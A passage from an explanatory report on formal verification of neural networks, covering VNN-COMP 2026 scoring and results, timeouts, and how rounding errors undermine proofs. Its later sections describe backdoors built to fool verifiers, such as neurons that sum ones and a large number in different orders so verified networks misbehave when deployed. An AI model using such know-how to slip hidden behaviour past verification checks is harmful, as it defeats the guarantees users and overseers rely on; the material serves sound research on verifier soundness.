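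Completeness is also harder to obtain for networks with smooth activation functions. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on each side, but splitting a tanh there gives two curved pieces that each still need a relaxation. The 2018 framework by Bunel and his co-authors therefore left out sigmoid and tanh networks.

A verifier can still split a smooth function into smaller and smaller pieces. Clip-and-Verify can use splits at any value, and Zhou and colleagues applied it to vision transformers, which contain several kinds of smooth function. It raised the verified share from 59% to 61% and halved the average time per proof. As the pieces shrink, the bounds approach the true values, so the search can eventually prove any property that holds with some margin. But if the output's true maximum exactly equals the permitted limit, a small gap may remain after every split, and the search may never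 end.

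## How often verifiers fail to decide or decide wrongly, 2020 to 2026

A complete verifier often has only a few minutes for each problem. The broadest evidence of what verifiers can decide in that time comes from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, which began in 2020. Its organisers, many of whom develop verifiers themselves, run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a fixed time limit for each problem.

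### What earns points

The 2026 competition kept the scoring described in the first section, with 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The same scores applied in 2024 and 2025, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers raised the penalty after 2022 and stopped giving a bonus for speed in 2024.

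A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a developer can expect to gain points by guessing that an undecided property holds only if they are more than 93.75% sure that it does.

The calculation assumes that someone notices every wrong answer. For most problems the organisers don't know the correct answer, so they accept "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. If the other tools expose a false "holds" with probability q, a wrong guess scores 10 − 160q points on average. When q is one half, guessing "holds" raises the expected score if the developer is more than 87.5% sure. When q is below one in sixteen, it does so however unsure the developer is.

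SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, guesses some of its answers. It samples the network's outputs, searches for the largest and smallest it can find, and answers "holds" if that range contains no violation, although a violation could lie outside it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited 204 of them and recorded only two wrong results for the tool. SobolBox scored 450.8 points, but would have scored less than 300 without its unsound answers. So although the competition penalises wrong answers heavily, it doesn't require a proof for each "holds".

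When a tool makes more mistakes, the penalty can cancel out the points from its correct answers. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones. The organisers also count a reported violation as wrong if it comes without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT ended up with −3,270 points, which counted as zero. It had 94 wrong results across the regular track, and would have placed third instead of fourth if it had answered "unknown" each time.

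### The winner and a minimal tool

In 2026, 13 tools competed in a regular track of 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, having also won in 2024 and 2025. vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months, largely with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

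α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 problems correctly, or 93.8%. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems undecided. In a smaller extended track it decided all 245 problems.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple that never splits a problem into cases. Its results help to show how much of this success depends on splitting. The tool first runs a PGD attack. If the attack fails, it tries CROWN's bounds and then CROWN with optimised slopes. If neither gives a proof, it answers "unknown". SuperSimple placed ninth and answered 1,551 problems correctly, or 46%.

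The next table compares the two tools on the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one problem.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proofs by SuperSimple | Solved by SuperSimple | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 150 | 120 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 72 | 53 | 84.7% | 100% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 21 | 81.7% | 84.4% |
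| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 161 | 76.2% | 100% |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 100 | 31 | 65.0% | 100% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 12 | 0 | 50.0% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 54 | 49.5% | 100% |
| ReluSplitter (altered networks) | 120 | 28 | 43.3% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 14 | 25.0% | 100% |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 17 | 24.6% | 98.6% |
| SoundnessBench (planted counterexamples) | 60 | 11 | 18.3% | 98.3% |
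| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 0 | 18.3% | 63.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0 | 17.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 26 | 13.4% | 100% |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 8 | 11.1% | 91.7% |

On the other eight benchmarks SuperSimple solved nothing, while α,β-CROWN solved between 61.5% and 100%.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. An attack is therefore enough to disprove most of the false properties in the competition, and α,β-CROWN's additional methods mainly produce proofs.

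SuperSimple's overall share depends heavily on safeNLP, where it found 662 of its counterexamples. On the other benchmarks, it solved 32% of the problems and α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

Some of the low figures result from the design of the benchmarks. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and vision transformer sets exclude images that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple's lack of proofs there doesn't mean that simple bounds fail on most images. The ReluSplitter benchmark includes networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons but the same outputs, which also favours tools that split.

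SuperSimple proved 120 of MalBeWare's properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish simple methods from advanced ones. Kaulen says one reason for entering SuperSimple was to identify such benchmarks.

### Which problems remained undecided

Of the 208 problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided, 207 involve networks that process or generate images. The vision transformers account for 77, CIFAR-100 for 40, CORA for 28, Tiny ImageNet for 23, and the certifiably trained classifiers for 22.

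The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which Reluplex had spent days, are no longer a challenge. Three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, in which most weights can only be +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and the other nine remain undecided.

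The figure of 208 is not an estimate of how often a verifier would fail on a new network. Removing easy images makes the competition harder than ordinary use, but other choices make it easier. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and developers can tune their tools to the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, though these include the vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, where its tool left the most problems undecided.

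### Timeouts on certifiably trained networks

A better estimate for one type of network comes from Kaulen's preparation of the certified training benchmark. He trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which mixes an interval loss with an adversarial one. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
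|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, or 5%. These runs alone took 832 hours and produced no answers.

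The 5% average includes a case where a complete verifier, given more than 16 minutes per image, couldn't determine which of two networks was more robust. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has almost six points less certified accuracy than the normal one, but more than twice as many timeouts. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the normal network's 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be either the more robust of the two or clearly the less robust.

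For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these problems, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. The time limit now averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 11 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved nothing, so simple bounds were not enough for any of the 27 problems on which α,β-CROWN found a proof.

### Competition networks and deployed models

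The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN failed to decide 77 of their 200 problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most neurons stable. Transformers contain several kinds of smooth function, which splitting doesn't make linear.

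The competition's transformers are much smaller than the ones in common use. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their creators replaced a standard operation with a simpler one. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer from 2020, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the competition's transformers. GPT-3, a language model from the same year, has 175 billion. Results on the smaller transformers give little reason to expect proofs about models this large.

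In the safeNLP language benchmark, the verified part is a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. A separate language model, which the proof doesn't cover, turns each sentence into the numbers that the classifier receives. The proof covers a box around the numbers for a sentence and a set of generated variations, so a user's own rewording might fall outside it.

Collins Aerospace contributed three small networks, each with at most 262,000 parameters, that predict the remaining useful life of aircraft components. Seven tools decided all 62 problems involving these networks. The undecided image problems may be largely irrelevant to engineers who use networks of this size.

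### Rounding errors in the verifier

A verifier can also give a wrong answer even if its method is provably sound, because the program implementing it rounds numbers. Reluplex's developers acknowledged this risk in 2017. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so they instead measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the equations when it exceeded one millionth.

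Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can be large when numbers of very different sizes meet. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 is the point beyond which only even whole numbers exist. Adding 1 to it gives 16,777,216 again. So the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. In the 64-bit format, the result is 1 in either order.

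Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They found misclassified inputs in regions that a complete verifier had declared free of them, and they also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave false guarantees. The 2025 paper *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that their attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

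Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked the optimisation solver inside a verifier by adding a few neurons to a network, chosen to cause numerical errors in the solver. The neurons served as a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that can change the network's behaviour. In 2025, researchers repeated the attack on several tools and found that whether a tool depended on a numerical solver mattered more than whether it was complete. The attack succeeded against MIPVerify (the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues), MN-BaB and RefinePoly, all of which use optimisation in some form. It failed against DeepPoly and DeepZ, two incomplete verifiers that only propagate bounds, and against the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN.

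Errors of this kind also occur without an attacker. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that the version of Marabou, Reluplex's successor, that placed third in that year's competition was unsound on the vision transformers. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no violation existed when the researchers expected a counterexample.

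### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves properties of an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, and its outputs can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed network's actual outputs.

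In one of its constructions, a neuron adds 512 ones, then a very large number ω, and then −ω. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, ω can be 16,777,216. If the program adds the ones first, every intermediate result is exact and the answer is 512. If it starts with ω, rounding removes each 1 as the program adds it, and the answer is 0.

Interval arithmetic can normally protect against rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. But if the verifier adds the ones first, no rounding occurs and both limits are 512, the exact answer, so the interval misses the 0 that another machine might return. If the verifier starts with ω, the same precaution gives an interval from 0 to 1,024, which contains both results.

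The researchers used such neurons as triggers for backdoors in an MNIST classifier. The altered network normally classified 98.11% of test images correctly, but only 0.11% when the trigger fired. One version worked when it received images in groups of ten but failed when it received them one at a time, even on the same graphics processor with the same software.

They then ran these networks through eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly, DeepZ, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. A tool passed if it did not certify any of 100 test images.

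- Every tool failed on a backdoor that responds to a difference in precision.
- Every tool passed on the easiest of three backdoors that respond to the order of addition.
- On the second, DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two extensions passed, which the researchers put down to luck.
- Every tool failed on the hardest, which uses the sum of ones above.

The failures affected both complete and incomplete verifiers. DeepPoly and DeepZ account for floating-point rounding, which had seemed an advantage over Reluplex, but their guarantee still applies to an ideal network that computes in exact arithmetic.

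The experiment used malicious networks, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary networks break a guarantee. In an ordinary network the rounding errors are usually small, so a guarantee proved with a comfortable margin would probably still hold. The hardest backdoor never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order in which a complex system might add numbers.

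They don't offer a practically sound verifier. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since the deployed network would still round. Deploying the network with a fixed order of operations could help, if the verifier followed that order exactly and used the same precision and rounding rules. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

### Catching false proofs

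If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed. The vision transformer benchmark is especially vulnerable because its creators removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample or which plain CROWN could verify. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the remaining 200. The tool ACT, which placed tenth overall, answered "holds" for all 200 and received full points.

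A program that printed "holds" without analyzing the network would have earned the same score as ACT, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers here may all have been correct, because most images that survive such a strong attack may well be robust. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition.

One remedy is to use problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic formulas into networks, in much the same way as the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the creator knows which ones. SoundnessBench's creators built in counterexamples that common attacks miss. The 2026 version has 60 problems, and seven tools solved at least one.

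| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong | Undecided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 39.6 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 26.4 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 problems correctly and still lost to vibecheck, which answered 53, because of a single wrong result. CORA found none of the planted counterexamples but made no false claims either. NeuralSAT gave almost twice as many correct answers as CORA and scored zero.

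The organisers' count of wrong results combines false proofs with invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 wrong results in the regular track, by far the most. Its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. An invalid counterexample is far less dangerous than a false proof, because anyone who runs the network on it will notice the error.

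### Stricter checks on counterexamples

Checking a counterexample also involves rounding. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be correct.

In the two-input network from the first section, the first output, y₁, never exceeds 6 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the property y₁ ≤ 6 holds. But y₁ equals 3x₁ − 3x₂ near the input (1, −1). If the check tolerates inputs up to 1.0001, it allows (1.0001, −1), where y₁ is 6.0003. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another received credit for finding a violation.

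In 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of a reference program, on an ordinary processor, and distinguish three outcomes:

- If the output breaks the required condition exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that answered "holds".
- If the output breaks the condition only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that answered "holds".
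- Otherwise, the answer is wrong.

The middle category protects a tool whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference program's, but it also lets two opposite answers both earn points in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so a counterexample very close to the limit might pass on one system and fail on another. Using one reference program makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but it doesn't determine what would happen on a user's machine.

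### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is evidence for "violated", and a verifier could give similar evidence for "holds" by recording why each case in its search contains no violation.

The one-input network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), gives a short example. To prove y < 0.6, the verifier assumes that y ≥ 0.6 and looks for a contradiction in each combination of phases:

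- Both ReLUs inactive: y = 0, so 0 ≥ 0.6.
- Both active: y = 0.5, so 0.5 ≥ 0.6.
- Only the first active: y = x and x ≤ 0.5, so 0.5 ≥ 0.6.
- Only the second active: x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, so 0 ≥ 0.5.

Every line ends in a contradiction, so no violation exists. In a larger network, each contradiction comes from multiplying many linear constraints by suitable numbers and adding the results. Finding those numbers is hard, but a small separate program can check the addition in exact arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The user then has to trust only the checker, and a rounding error in the search can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects.

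Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added proof production of this kind to Marabou in 2022. It addresses a weakness that Barrett and Katz had acknowledged five years earlier, when they worked on Reluplex. Other groups have since developed their own methods. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but in 2026 tools could still answer "holds" without a proof.

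The size of such proofs is likely to be an obstacle. The drone property in the previous section took 1.1 billion cases, and a proof in this form would need a contradiction for each case that the search closed. The proof could expose a solver's mistake, like the one in Marabou in 2024, but it would still describe the ideal network, so it would not detect a backdoor that responds to the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers.
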